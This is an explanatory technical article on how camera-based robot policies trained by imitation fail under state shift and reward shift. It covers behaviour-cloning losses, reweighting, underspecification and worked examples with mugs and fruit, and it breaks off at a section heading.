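# State Shift and Reward Shift in Robot Policies Trained by Imitation from Camera Images

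## How a robot learns to act from camera images and demonstrations

Imitation learning programs a robot with examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers repeatedly record a person using the robot to do a task, such as grasping a cup. They then fit a neural network to the recordings so that it outputs similar motions when it receives similar camera images. A robot's *policy* is the function that picks its next action from what it observes. Roboticists call it an *end-to-end visuomotor policy* if one network maps images to motor commands, with no hand-built stage for locating objects or planning a route. This type of policy goes back to *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015), which trained a network of 92,000 parameters to turn images into motor torques on a PR2 robot. That work used a cost function and a search procedure, whereas later work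 copies human demonstrations.

These policies can fail when the scene differs from the training scenes (a state shift) or when the user wants something other than what the demonstrators were doing (a reward shift). Both weaknesses are related to what the training includes and leaves out.

### One task from recording to use

In one task from *VLA-ACL* (2026), a paper on making robot policies faster, the robot lifts the lid off a pot, picks the vegetable that the instruction calls for, and puts the lid back. It uses its right arm, and two cameras film the scene. A person produces the training data by *teleoperating* the robot, which means controlling it remotely. The platform follows a design called ALOHA, in which the operator moves a separate pair of mechanical arms by hand and the robot's arms follow. At every time step, a computer stores the camera images together with the operator's command,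 a short list of numbers that typically gives a target angle for each joint and an opening width for the gripper.

One such recording, from the untouched table to the closed pot, is a *demonstration*. The experimenters collected 50 to 100 per task. At the platform's rate of 25 actions a second, a twenty-second demonstration would contain 500 pairs of observation and action, and fifty demonstrations would contain 25,000. These pairs would be less varied than the same number of independent ones, because neighbouring images are nearly identical and all the pairs come from only fifty runs of the task.

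To train the network, engineers feed it a recorded observation, compare its output with the action the operator took, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference. They repeat this over the whole collection of demonstrations. This is called *behaviour cloning*. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses the term for methods that fit the demonstrations by supervised learning alone. In that paper's setting, the learner does not interact with the expert or the environment after the demonstrations are recorded.

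After training, the network controls the robot without a human operator. The cameras take an image, the network returns an action, the arm moves, and the cameras take the next image of a slightly changed scene. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output affects the next input. The demonstrations were also recorded in a closed loop, but a person chose the actions. The image at step 40 depended on the operator's first 39 actions during recording, whereas it now depends on the network's. Small errors in the network's actions can therefore move the robot away from the states it was trained on.

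### States, observations and the loss

The usual formal description is a four-part tuple, which Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) write as $M = \langle S, A, T, R \rangle$ in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*.

- $S$ is the set of *states*. A state is the actual situation of robot and objects: the joint angles, where the lid lies, where each vegetable lies.
- $A$ is the set of *actions* available to the robot.
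- $T$ gives the *transitions*: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the *reward function*, a number for each state and action that expresses how good they are for the task.

An episode begins in an *initial state* and runs for at most $H$ time steps, the *horizon*. The initial states in training form a set $S_0^{\text{train}}$, and those the robot encounters in use form a set $S_0^{\text{test}}$. In the pot task, an initial state is one arrangement of the pot, lid and vegetables with the arm at rest. The 20-second episode above has a horizon of 500 time steps.

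The robot receives an *observation*, which is mostly images, rather than the state itself. In experiments by Levine's group, the state had between 14 and 32 numbers and the observation had around 200,000, nearly all of them pixels. The observation still lacks some information that matters, since a camera cannot show a carrot behind the pot or the weight of the lid. It usually also includes readings from the robot's own body. For the humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026), the observation consists of two head-camera images, one of them wide-angle, plus the upper-body joint positions, the tilt and heading of the torso and the height of the base. Peng and colleagues write the policy as a function from states to actions for short, but their networks also work from colour images.

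With this notation the training objective of behaviour cloning fits on one line. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations, $o_t^i$ the observation at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $a_t^i$ the action the expert took there, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with network weights $\theta$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d\big(\pi_\theta(o_t^i),\, a_t^i\big)$$

where $d$ is some distance between two actions, often the squared difference summed over the joints. If the operator commanded 30 and 45 degrees for two joints and the network returns 32 and 44, that step contributes 4 + 1 = 5. Training looks for the weights that make the average small. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, state the objective in terms of probability: the policy should give the recorded actions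 the highest possible likelihood. For a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its preferred action, the two versions have the same solution.

$R$ does not appear in this expression. In a toy task that illustrates this, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a coloured goal in the bottom right. Peng and colleagues define the training reward by the agent's distance from the goal, make ten demonstrations of 20 steps each, and train the policy on them by supervised learning. The reward explains why the demonstrated routes end where they do, but supervised learning does not use it, so the demonstrators' aims affect the network only through the actions they took.

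*Reinforcement learning*, unlike imitation learning, uses reward in training. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions and receives reward for the results, and the algorithm changes the policy to collect more of it. The training data therefore include states that the policy itself has reached. The two methods combine easily. Physical Intelligence, a US robotics start-up, used reinforcement learning in its π*0.6 model of November 2025 to raise the success rate of its general-purpose policies.

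### Action chunks, diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

Most current policies use *action chunking*, in which the network predicts the next several actions from one observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network receives a new image. The pot-lid robot uses chunks of 25 actions, which last one second. The humanoid in *CLIFT* executes 1.6 seconds of actions before it replans. The model in *ScaleVLA* (2026), which has 552 billion parameters, predicts 16 steps on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, and the robot executes eight of them.

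Within a chunk, the policy runs open-loop and does not respond to new images, so if somebody moves the carrot, the arm keeps moving towards where it was. Still, Lazzati and colleagues report that chunked policies do better than single-step ones across a range of settings, and that, to their knowledge, nearly every large training effort since the 2023 method ACT has used them. Part of the reason is how people demonstrate tasks. On 90 LIBERO tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted the operator's action better than the current image did, which is consistent with people reacting with a delay.

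A *diffusion policy* can learn more than one way to do a task. Suppose half the demonstrations go around the pot from the left and half from the right. A network that minimises squared error with a single output will settle near the average route, which runs into the pot. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action or a chunk, so it can produce the left-hand route on one occasion and the right-hand route on another.

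*ScaleVLA* uses a closely related method called flow matching. Training blends a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded motion. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and takes four steps along the predicted direction to get a chunk it can execute. As before, the loss is a squared error whose target comes from the demonstrations, and it doesn't include a reward.

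It is less clear that diffusion policies are popular because they can represent two routes to the same goal. Lazzati and colleagues found no significant variety of this kind in the diffusion policies they trained, and Simchowitz and colleagues argue that such policies can help even when a single expert always acts the same way.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes a written instruction as well as images. Developers usually build one by training a large network on pictures and text, then adding a part that generates motion. For instance, Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a language model of four billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million, according to The Decoder's news report *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The instruction lets one network perform many tasks, since the right motion for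 a given image can depend on the instruction.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a current example, announced on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes its July predecessor controlling a humanoid. Told to put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. A smaller model from the same release could adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

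The newer system still learns from demonstrations, but no longer only from them. The Argentine news outlet Infobae reports in *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) that DeepMind combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which another Google model generated from filmed scenes. The account of behaviour cloning above therefore describes the core of these systems, but not everything their makers do.

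### What a success rate measures

A policy with a low loss may still fail to put the lid on the pot. Lazzati and colleagues use the squared error on held-out demonstrations to measure how well a policy fits the data, and they explicitly do not treat it as a proxy for task success. Success is usually measured by the *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. In their notation, this rate estimates the probability that the policy reaches a successful state within $H$ steps from an initial state drawn from a distribution $P_0$.

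The experimenter has to decide what counts as success. In Peng and colleagues' grid task, the agent succeeds if it is within a set radius of the goal after 20 steps. This kind of measure gives no partial credit, so a robot that lifts the lid, picks the right vegetable and then drops the lid on the table scores zero, the same as one that never moved.

The success rate is also an estimate from a limited number of trials. Sixteen successes in twenty trials give a rate of 80%, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. On real robots, where every trial takes somebody's time, comparisons can depend on very small differences. In *VLA-ACL*, the faster policy had one more failed trial than the original on each of two tasks out of four. A difference of that size is almost no evidence about which policy is better.

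More trials would fix that problem, but the success rate would still depend on $P_0$, which is part of its definition. The evaluator chooses the tables, objects, positions and instructions from which the trials start, and the same network with the same weights can have a very different success rate under another choice. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports results for one model on 50 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. The overall success rate was 58.08%. It was 80.8% on single-step tasks of kinds seen in training, 60.0% on seen tasks that chain several steps together, and 30.6% on chained tasks not seen in training. The same model would have had a lower overall rate on a benchmark with a larger share of unseen tasks.

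Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports DeepMind's result of 96% for a humanoid using Gemini Robotics 2.5 on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen. The company describes the work as a pilot. The robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and set them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, so the 96% applies only to those brackets and bins on those two lines. DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The article says the success rate on these tasks was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task. These are relative increases, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

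## What counts as a state shift and what counts as a reward shift

A robot's success rate depends on the situations its trials start from and on what the evaluator counts as success. Both can change once the robot leaves the laboratory, and Peng and colleagues define a shift for each. Engineers train a policy on initial states $S_0^{\text{train}}$ with a reward function $R$. A user then runs it from initial states $S_0^{\text{test}}$ and judges it by a reward function $R'$. A *state shift* is a difference between $S_0^{\text{train}}$ and $S_0^{\text{test}}$, and a *reward shift* is a difference between $R$ and $R'$. The two can occur separately or together, and Peng and colleagues treat both as unknown to the user at the time of use.

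### Mugs, fruit and visual concepts

Their main example is a household robot that learned to handle ceramic and metal mugs in a factory. Its new owner has a glass mug, tells the robot "get my mug", and watches it crash. The change to glass is a state shift. If the owner wants all mugs handled alike, and the glass one has a similar size and shape, the actions the robot already performs for ceramic mugs would also work.

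However, the owner may regard the glass object as a cup and not want it when asking for a mug. The material then matters to the owner's reward, and the correct action is different even though the scene and the words are the same as before.

The second example is "get the fruit". The demonstrators only fetched apples, so the reward behind the training data was "get the apples", but the user would be happy with any fruit.

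Peng and colleagues describe state shifts using *visual concepts* instead of pixels. A function $\Phi$ turns an image into a list of each object's presence and its properties, such as colour and shape. Each property is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its value. If the possible colours are red, green, blue and yellow, a green goal is (0, 1, 0, 0) and an absent goal is (0, 0, 0, 0). A state shift is then an edit to this list. Moving the 1 in the colour row recolours an object, clearing the row removes it, and filling an empty row adds a new object, such as a cat. Their simplest test environment has one concept with four values, while their tabletop environment, VIMA, has 29 shapes and 81 colours.

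A concept is *task-irrelevant* if changing it should not change the robot's actions, and *task-relevant* if it should. Whether a concept is task-relevant depends on $R'$, so it cannot be determined from the image alone. The list of concepts is also incomplete. Peng and colleagues assume only that it captures some of the properties that affect behaviour, and it omits the objects' positions.

### Where the reward is in a cloned policy

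Behaviour cloning has no reward in its loss, so $R$ in these definitions stands for the goal that the demonstrators pursued during recording. A policy that copies them well behaves like one optimised for $R$. The demonstrators need not have written $R$ down as a function. If they always walk past the pears and pick up an apple, their behaviour fits a reward for apples, though it also fits some other rewards.

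In a reward shift where only the user's wishes change, and the scenes and instruction stay the same, the robot makes exactly the same motions as before, but their score is different. After a state shift, the images are new, and the robot's motions may change in ways that the demonstrations do not determine.

### Covariate shift and reweighting

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the input variables (*covariates*) changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered cases such as sample surveys, where the inputs in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population.

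The standard remedy is to give each training example a weight equal to the ratio of the two input probabilities:

$$w(o) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(o)}{p_{\text{train}}(o)}$$

This works because multiplying the training probability of an observation by its weight gives its test probability, so the weighted average loss on the training data equals the average loss in use. Suppose 90% of the training scenes contain a ceramic mug and 10% a metal one, while in the user's kitchen each appears in half the scenes. The weights are 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for ceramic and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for metal. If the policy's average error is 1 on ceramic mugs and 4 on metal ones, the unweighted training average is 1.3, while the weighted average is 2.5, the same as the average error in the kitchen.

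Shimodaira found that this ratio is the best choice of weight, in the limit of large samples, when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship exactly. With such a model, greater accuracy on one kind of input means less accuracy on another, and the weights favour the inputs that matter in use. A model flexible enough to fit both kinds of mug avoids this tradeoff, so it gains little from the weights when there is plenty of data.

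Reweighting the training examples cannot repair a reward shift. Suppose every demonstrator in a scene with an apple and a pear reached for the apple, but the user wants the pear. Whatever weight an engineer gives those examples, the recorded action is still a reach for the apple. Theorists call a change in the correct output for a given input *concept shift*. Repairing it takes information about the new outputs, such as a demonstration of reaching for the pear or a clearer instruction.

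State shift does not exactly match covariate shift. Shimodaira's covariate shift concerns all the inputs that the model receives, whereas $S_0^{\text{test}}$ contains only the situations in which episodes start. Because the robot acts in a closed loop, the distribution of later images can change even if the initial states do not.

### New probabilities and new kinds of scene

The kitchen in the example contained the same two materials as the factory, in different proportions. A glass mug, however, has zero probability in the training data, so the ratio $w$ is undefined for it, and no weighting of the ceramic and metal examples can produce an example with glass.

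A point belongs to the *support* of a distribution if every open region around it has positive probability. The definition uses regions because any one exact image has probability zero if pixel values vary continuously. Chen and Xia (2025) use this standard definition in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, and they use the term *support mismatch* for cases where the inputs in use include points outside the training support.

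Support mismatch also undermines the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift. Chen and Xia start from an existing bound for classifiers with two classes, which limits the error in use by the sum of three terms:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(\mathcal{D}^S_X, \mathcal{D}^T_X) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{T}|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error of the model $h$ on the training distribution, $d$ measures how far apart the input distributions are, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the correct outputs in training and in use. The last term, which stands for concept shift, is the average disagreement between $f_S$ and $f_T$ over the training inputs or over the inputs in use, whichever average is smaller.

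For inputs outside the training support, $f_S$ can take any value without changing the training distribution. An average that includes those inputs can therefore also take any value, and nobody can estimate it, because the training distribution yields no samples there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the same objection to the bound.

So the demonstrations cannot show whether the correct action for a glass mug has changed. Peng and colleagues' definition avoids this gap in principle, because a reward function assigns a number to every state and action, including states that no demonstrator met. The factory's $R$ has some value for fetching a glass mug, but nobody wrote it down, and recordings with ceramic and metal mugs do not reveal it. Even when the definition clearly separates a state shift from a reward shift, it can therefore be impossible to tell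 from the data which one has occurred.

Chen and Xia propose a measure that remains defined. They match the inputs in use with training inputs by *optimal transport*, which pairs two distributions so that the total distance between matched inputs is as small as possible, and compare the correct outputs within each pair. A glass mug might be matched with a ceramic mug of the same shape, and the shift would be the difference between the two correct grasps. The result depends on how one measures distance between images. In raw pixels, a transparent mug on a table may be closer to an empty table than to a ceramic mug. The theory also allows distances in a network's learned representation, which may be more sensible but make the measured shift depend on that network.

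Many cases fall between a change of proportions and a completely new scene. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes that the density ratio stays below a fixed limit or is known exactly. Robot data can easily break the first assumption. If one recording in a thousand shows a glass mug and the user owns only glass mugs, that recording gets a weight of 1,000 and all the others get zero. The weighted loss is then correct on average, but it depends on a single demonstration.

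### Splitting the loss into two parts

When a robot disappoints its user, part of the shortfall can come from the demonstrators' goal and part from the copying. A simple identity separates them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the success rate of a policy $\pi$ on the test states, scored by the user's reward $R'$. Let $\pi^*_{R'}$ be the best policy for $R'$, $\pi^*_{R}$ the best policy for $R$, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that the robot learned. Then

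$$J(\pi^*_{R'}) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \big[J(\pi^*_{R'}) - J(\pi^*_{R})\big] + \big[J(\pi^*_{R}) - J(\hat{\pi})\big]$$

The equation always holds because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts $J(\pi^*_R)$. The first bracket is the performance lost by pursuing the wrong goal perfectly, and the second is the performance lost by pursuing that goal imperfectly.

In the fruit example, the user wants any fruit and every kitchen scene contains some, but the demonstrators fetched only apples. Suppose 60% of the scenes contain an apple, and the learned policy succeeds in 80% of those scenes and in none of the others.

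- The best policy for the user's goal succeeds in 100% of the scenes.
- The best policy for the demonstrators' goal succeeds in 60%, because it has nothing to fetch in the rest.
- The learned policy succeeds in 0.8 × 60% = 48%.

Of the 52 points lost, 40 come from the reward and 12 from imitation. More demonstrations with apples could recover at most those 12. An engineer who tested the same robot only on scenes with apples, and counted fetching the apple as success, would report a success rate of 80%.

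The reward part also depends on the test states. If every kitchen had an apple, the two best policies would do equally well and the reward part would be zero, even though $R$ and $R'$ would still differ. A reward shift can therefore go unnoticed until the scenes change.

The imitation part includes errors that state shift doesn't cause, since a policy also makes mistakes on scenes like those it was trained on. Suppose the policy succeeds in 95% of new scenes from the training distribution, all of which contain an apple. The same 5% error rate on the 60% of kitchen scenes with apples would account for 3 of the 12 points, and the new kitchens would account for the other 9.

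The reward part cannot be negative, because by definition no policy does better under $R'$ than $\pi^*_{R'}$. The imitation part can be negative if the network makes mistakes that happen to suit the user. For example, if it confuses pomegranates with apples, it may bring back a pomegranate in half of the scenes without an apple. The user counts these as successes, although the demonstrators would count them as mistakes. The network's success rate then rises by 20 points to 68%, which is 8 points above that of the best policy for the demonstrators' goal.

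The 60% figure depends on an unstated assumption that the best policy for $R$ stands still when the scene has no apple. Because $R$ rewards only apples, standing still and bringing a pear earn the same reward in that scene, so both are optimal. Breaking the tie another way would change the split between the two parts.

### Five places where a shift can begin

A change in the scene and a change in the user's goal are not the only things that can go wrong between training and use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of interaction as a product of probabilities,

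$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

and treat each factor as a possible source of shift. For a robot in a kitchen, the five factors look like this:

- *Initial states*: how the room and the objects are arranged when the episode begins.
- *Observation*: how the camera turns a given situation into an image.
- *Policy implementation*: how the computer turns fixed network weights into actions. Storing the weights at lower precision, so that they fit a small onboard computer, can change the actions without any further training.
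- *Transitions*: what happens when the robot performs an action. A heavier lid moves differently under the same command.
- *Reward*: how good the result is.

In this scheme, a shift occurs only if one of these mechanisms changes. If the robot reaches unfamiliar states only because its learned policy differs from the demonstrator's, Wibowo and colleagues count that as a consequence of learning, not a shift.

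Peng and colleagues' state shift corresponds to the first factor and their reward shift to the last. The correspondence is looser for rewards because their scheme comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent still in training receives the new rewards and can adapt to them. A cloned policy receives no rewards, so its $R'$ exists only in the user's judgement.

Some cases need a convention. Wibowo and colleagues assign appearance and layout that stay fixed during an episode to the initial states, camera position to observation, and lighting that moves during the episode to transitions. They then sort published results on simulated robot-hand tasks by these categories. PIE-G, a method meant to make image-based policies robust, lost about 30% of its training success rate under the harder colour changes and about 81% under the harder camera-view changes. Another method, SGQN, lost about 64%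 and 43%. The ranking of the two methods reverses, so it is useful to name the source of a shift. These figures are approximate because the researchers read the training values off published graphs.

The observation factor also complicates the rule that a reward shift changes the correct action for the same input, because a change in the camera can do this too. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera has been mirrored, so the right side looks like the left. The image "left" still appears 70% of the time, so a monitor that checked only the images would not detect the change. But an agent that has to walk to the middle must now turn the other way when that image appears.

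The correct action for the same image has changed, but the goal has not. A heavier lid has a similar effect if its weight is not visible in the image. Concept shift in the statistical sense is therefore broader than reward shift. Identifying a reward shift requires comparing the actual situations and outcomes that the two reward functions score highly, and images alone are not enough for this.

Written instructions can also change, and a vision-language-action model receives them as input. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by its initial states, its instruction and a test of success. It calls a change visual if the initial images change, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if the expert's actions change, and one change can be all three. Changing "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink"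 is semantic and behavioural. The user's goal is new, but the network at least has an input, the instruction, that distinguishes the two tasks.

Reward shift in the fruit example is harder to deal with because the instruction "get the fruit" stays the same while its meaning changes. Under Gao and colleagues' definitions, this change is purely behavioural. But the only purely behavioural types in their list of 22 are hidden physical properties, such as an object's mass or a surface's friction, and none of them covers two users who mean different things by the same words.

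A shift they call "behavioural" can still be covariate shift. If the carrot lies somewhere else, the arm has to move differently, but the image is different too, so one fixed rule linking images to correct actions can be right for both positions. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) uses the same split relative to a data set. If at least one recorded demonstration shows the behaviour the new task needs and only the picture differs, for example because of extra objects on the table, the robot has to generalise visually. If every recorded demonstration shows different behaviour, as with a moved object, the generalisation is behavioural.

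Different kinds of training help a policy meet the two demands. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained model as little as one demonstration of a new task and then let it practise by trial and error. The adapted policies largely kept their tolerance to visual and wording changes from pretraining. Practice made them more reliable when the objects were in nearby positions, but tasks that required a new way of handling the object remained difficult.

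### A new image of the same state acts like a new policy

When only the image changes, the correct motion does not, so the learned policy's whole loss of performance comes from how the network responds to the new pixels. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, make this precise for policies that act on the current image alone. Let $\xi$ stand for one way of rendering the world, including its lighting, colours and background, and let $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ produces image $o$ under it. The *induced state policy* is

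$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

The policy over states gives the probability of each action in each state, averaged over the images that the state can produce. Suppose a mug stands on the left, and the network reaches left with probability 0.95 under the training lights and 0.30 under a blue lamp. The network's policy over images is the same under both lights, but its policy over states changes and is much worse under the blue lamp.

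Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running $\pi$ under rendering $\xi$ produces the same distribution of states and actions as running $\pi_\xi$ directly on the states. The gap between two renderings therefore equals the gap between two policies in an unchanged world. In the fruit identity, a change of rendering alone can affect only the imitation part, provided that the best policies are defined on states. If a rendering were so dark that no image showed the fruit, all of the resulting loss would count as imitation loss, although no policy working from those images could do better than guess.

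Their benchmark tests this in a two-dimensional platform game where a figure has to run and jump to the right. They kept the rules of the game fixed and trained a standard image-based agent by reinforcement learning, with ten runs for each of 34 pairs of training and test renderings. The average success rates were as follows.

| What changed in the picture | Success, training rendering | Success, test rendering |
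|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the figure | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Extra figures on the screen | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The filters reduced the average distance the agent covered by only 12%, so it usually kept running but failed to finish. Cherepanov and colleagues also report that an agent that always moves right and jumps, whatever is on the screen, succeeds 59% of the time, though with a much lower total reward. The trained agent finished less often than that when the filters or lighting changed. Results also vary widely within a category. Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success on a noisy one, while agents trained on three background pictures lost none on a new picture.

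These numbers cannot be applied to robot arms. The agent learned from rewards in a simple game, and the researchers chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study to include both mild and severe failures. They also recorded the best result each run reached during training, which inflates the test figures. The equivalence between a new rendering and a new policy does not depend on these details, and it holds for policies without memory, whether cloned or trained by reward.

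### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to changes that a household or tabletop robot might meet.

| Case | Changed component | Correct motion for this user | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glass mug, to be handled like any other | Initial states | Same as for a ceramic mug | State shift, task-irrelevant |
| A cat in the room, out of the way | Initial states | Same as without the cat | State shift, task-irrelevant |
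| A moved camera | Observation | Same as before the move | Neither, strictly |
| The goal in another corner | Initial states | A new route | State shift, task-relevant |
| A distractor in the path | Initial states | A detour | State shift, task-relevant |
| A user who counts a glass mug as a cup | Initial states, and possibly reward | Leave it and look for another mug | State shift, possibly with a reward shift |

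Whether a moved camera counts as a state shift depends on the definition of a state. Peng and colleagues represent states as images, so in their notation a new viewpoint changes the set of initial states. In Wibowo and colleagues' scheme, a state is the actual arrangement of robot and objects, which moving the camera does not change. The policy's inputs change under either definition. After the camera moves ten centimetres sideways, the same image can also correspond to a different arrangement, because a mug in the middle of the picture would now be at a different place on the table. Neither reweighting the old examples nor asking the user what they want would help with this.

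A change can be task-relevant without being a reward shift. When the goal is in another corner or a distractor is in the path, the robot has to move differently, but the reward is still for being close to the goal, as in training. Peng and colleagues include both changes among the test tasks of their grid environment, which has no distractors in training. They always count a moved goal as task-relevant, but count a distractor as task-relevant only when it is in the way.

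Even the first row depends on the glass mug differing from the ceramic one only in how it looks. Glass may also be more slippery or break more easily. In that case the transitions change too, and a grip that is safe for a ceramic mug can drop or crack a glass one, even if the user wants the same thing as the demonstrators.

The last row certainly contains a state shift, because the factory had no glass mugs. It contains a reward shift only if the demonstrators would have fetched the glass mug when asked for a mug, and their recordings do not show whether they would have. If the robot leaves the glass mug on the table, that is a failure for the owner who calls the object a mug and correct behaviour for the owner who calls it a cup, but the video looks the same in both homes.

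## Why demonstrations do not fix what a policy does on unfamiliar images

When a camera films a glass mug that no demonstration contained, the network still returns an action. Peng and colleagues write that an end-to-end policy "can behave arbitrarily" if the initial states in use differ from those in training. They cite Shimodaira's paper on covariate shift at that point and do not argue for the claim. A full argument needs four premises:

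- The training loss depends only on the policy's outputs at the recorded observations.
- The network can represent many functions that agree at those observations and differ elsewhere.
- The images in use lie elsewhere.
- Nothing else in training selects among those functions.

If all four statements were true, training would not constrain the policy's action in a new scene at all. The statement about the loss is true by definition, because behaviour cloning averages errors only over the recorded pairs of images and actions, so other images do not affect it. Engineers can add altered copies of the images to the training set, but the loss still depends only on the enlarged set.

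It is hard to deny that a large network can represent many functions that fit the demonstrations but differ on other images. If a policy fits the demonstrations, adding a function that is zero at every recorded image and non-zero somewhere else gives another policy that fits equally well. A small network might be too rigid to represent such sums, but *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100 million parameters and 50 to 200 demonstrations as typical for a diffusion policy. The dispute is therefore about how unfamiliar the new images really are, and about what else in training determines which of these functions the network learns.

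### Two features that never come apart

Suppose a robot has to reach for a cup somewhere along a table, and in every demonstration the cup happened to stand right in front of a lamp. Let $f_1$ be the position of the cup and $f_2$ that of the lamp, each running from 0 at the left end of the table to 1 at the right end. The action $a$ is the position to which the arm moves. In all the demonstrations $a = f_1 = f_2$, so these three policies have a loss of exactly zero:

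$$a = f_1, \qquad a = f_2, \qquad a = 3f_1 - 2f_2$$

The user then moves the lamp, so that the cup is at 0.5 and the lamp at 0.9. The three policies output 0.5, 0.9 and −0.3, which send the arm to the cup, to the lamp, and to a point beyond the left end of the table. Any two weights that add up to 1 also fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the demonstrations are consistent with every possible output for this image.

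Neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor a test on held-out demonstrations would separate these policies, because the cup and the lamp coincide in both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out results. It documents such predictors behaving very differently in deployment in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes deliberately training several models to perform similarly in the training domain but behave differently outside it, and concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent.

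Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, still ends at one particular policy. Because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its starting value, and training stops once the weights add up to 1.

| Starting weights on cup and lamp | Weights after training | Output with cup at 0.5, lamp at 0.9 |
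|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 and −2.5 | 3 and −2 | −0.3 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 |

All four rows use the same demonstrations. The output also depends on the scale of the inputs. If the network receives the lamp's position in units that make the numbers three times as large, training from zero weights gives an output of 0.86, close to the lamp, because larger inputs cause larger weight changes.

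In this small model, the starting weights and the scale of the inputs determine which of the infinitely many policies that fit the demonstrations is learned, but neither has anything to do with which object the user wants.

### How unfamiliar a new image is

Every image that a robot receives in use is new, since camera noise alone makes it differ from all the recorded ones. If demonstrations left a policy's behaviour arbitrary on every new image, it would be arbitrary even for a ceramic mug on the factory's own table, where cloned policies often work well. Something in training must therefore favour functions that respond to a new picture of a ceramic mug much as they do to the recorded ones.

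The argument is more plausible for images outside the training support, such as a picture of a glass mug, or one in which the cup and the lamp are apart. A possible reply is that a smooth policy cannot change much there either, as long as the image is close to a recorded one. In symbols, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\| \le L\,\|o - o'\|$$

for any two images $o$ and $o'$. This does protect against camera noise, but a small change in the scene can be a large change in pixels.

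An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Switching on a lamp that raises every number by 0.1 moves the image by a distance of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Moving a mug that covers 20 by 20 pixels changes about 2,400 numbers, counting both its old and new positions. If each changes by 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × √2,400, or about 24. The lamp should not change the action and the mug's new position should change it a lot, but the lamp moves the image further. Any $L$ large enough for the policy to follow the mug also allows the lamp to change the action by more than one and a half times as much.

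### Cues that accompany the expert's action

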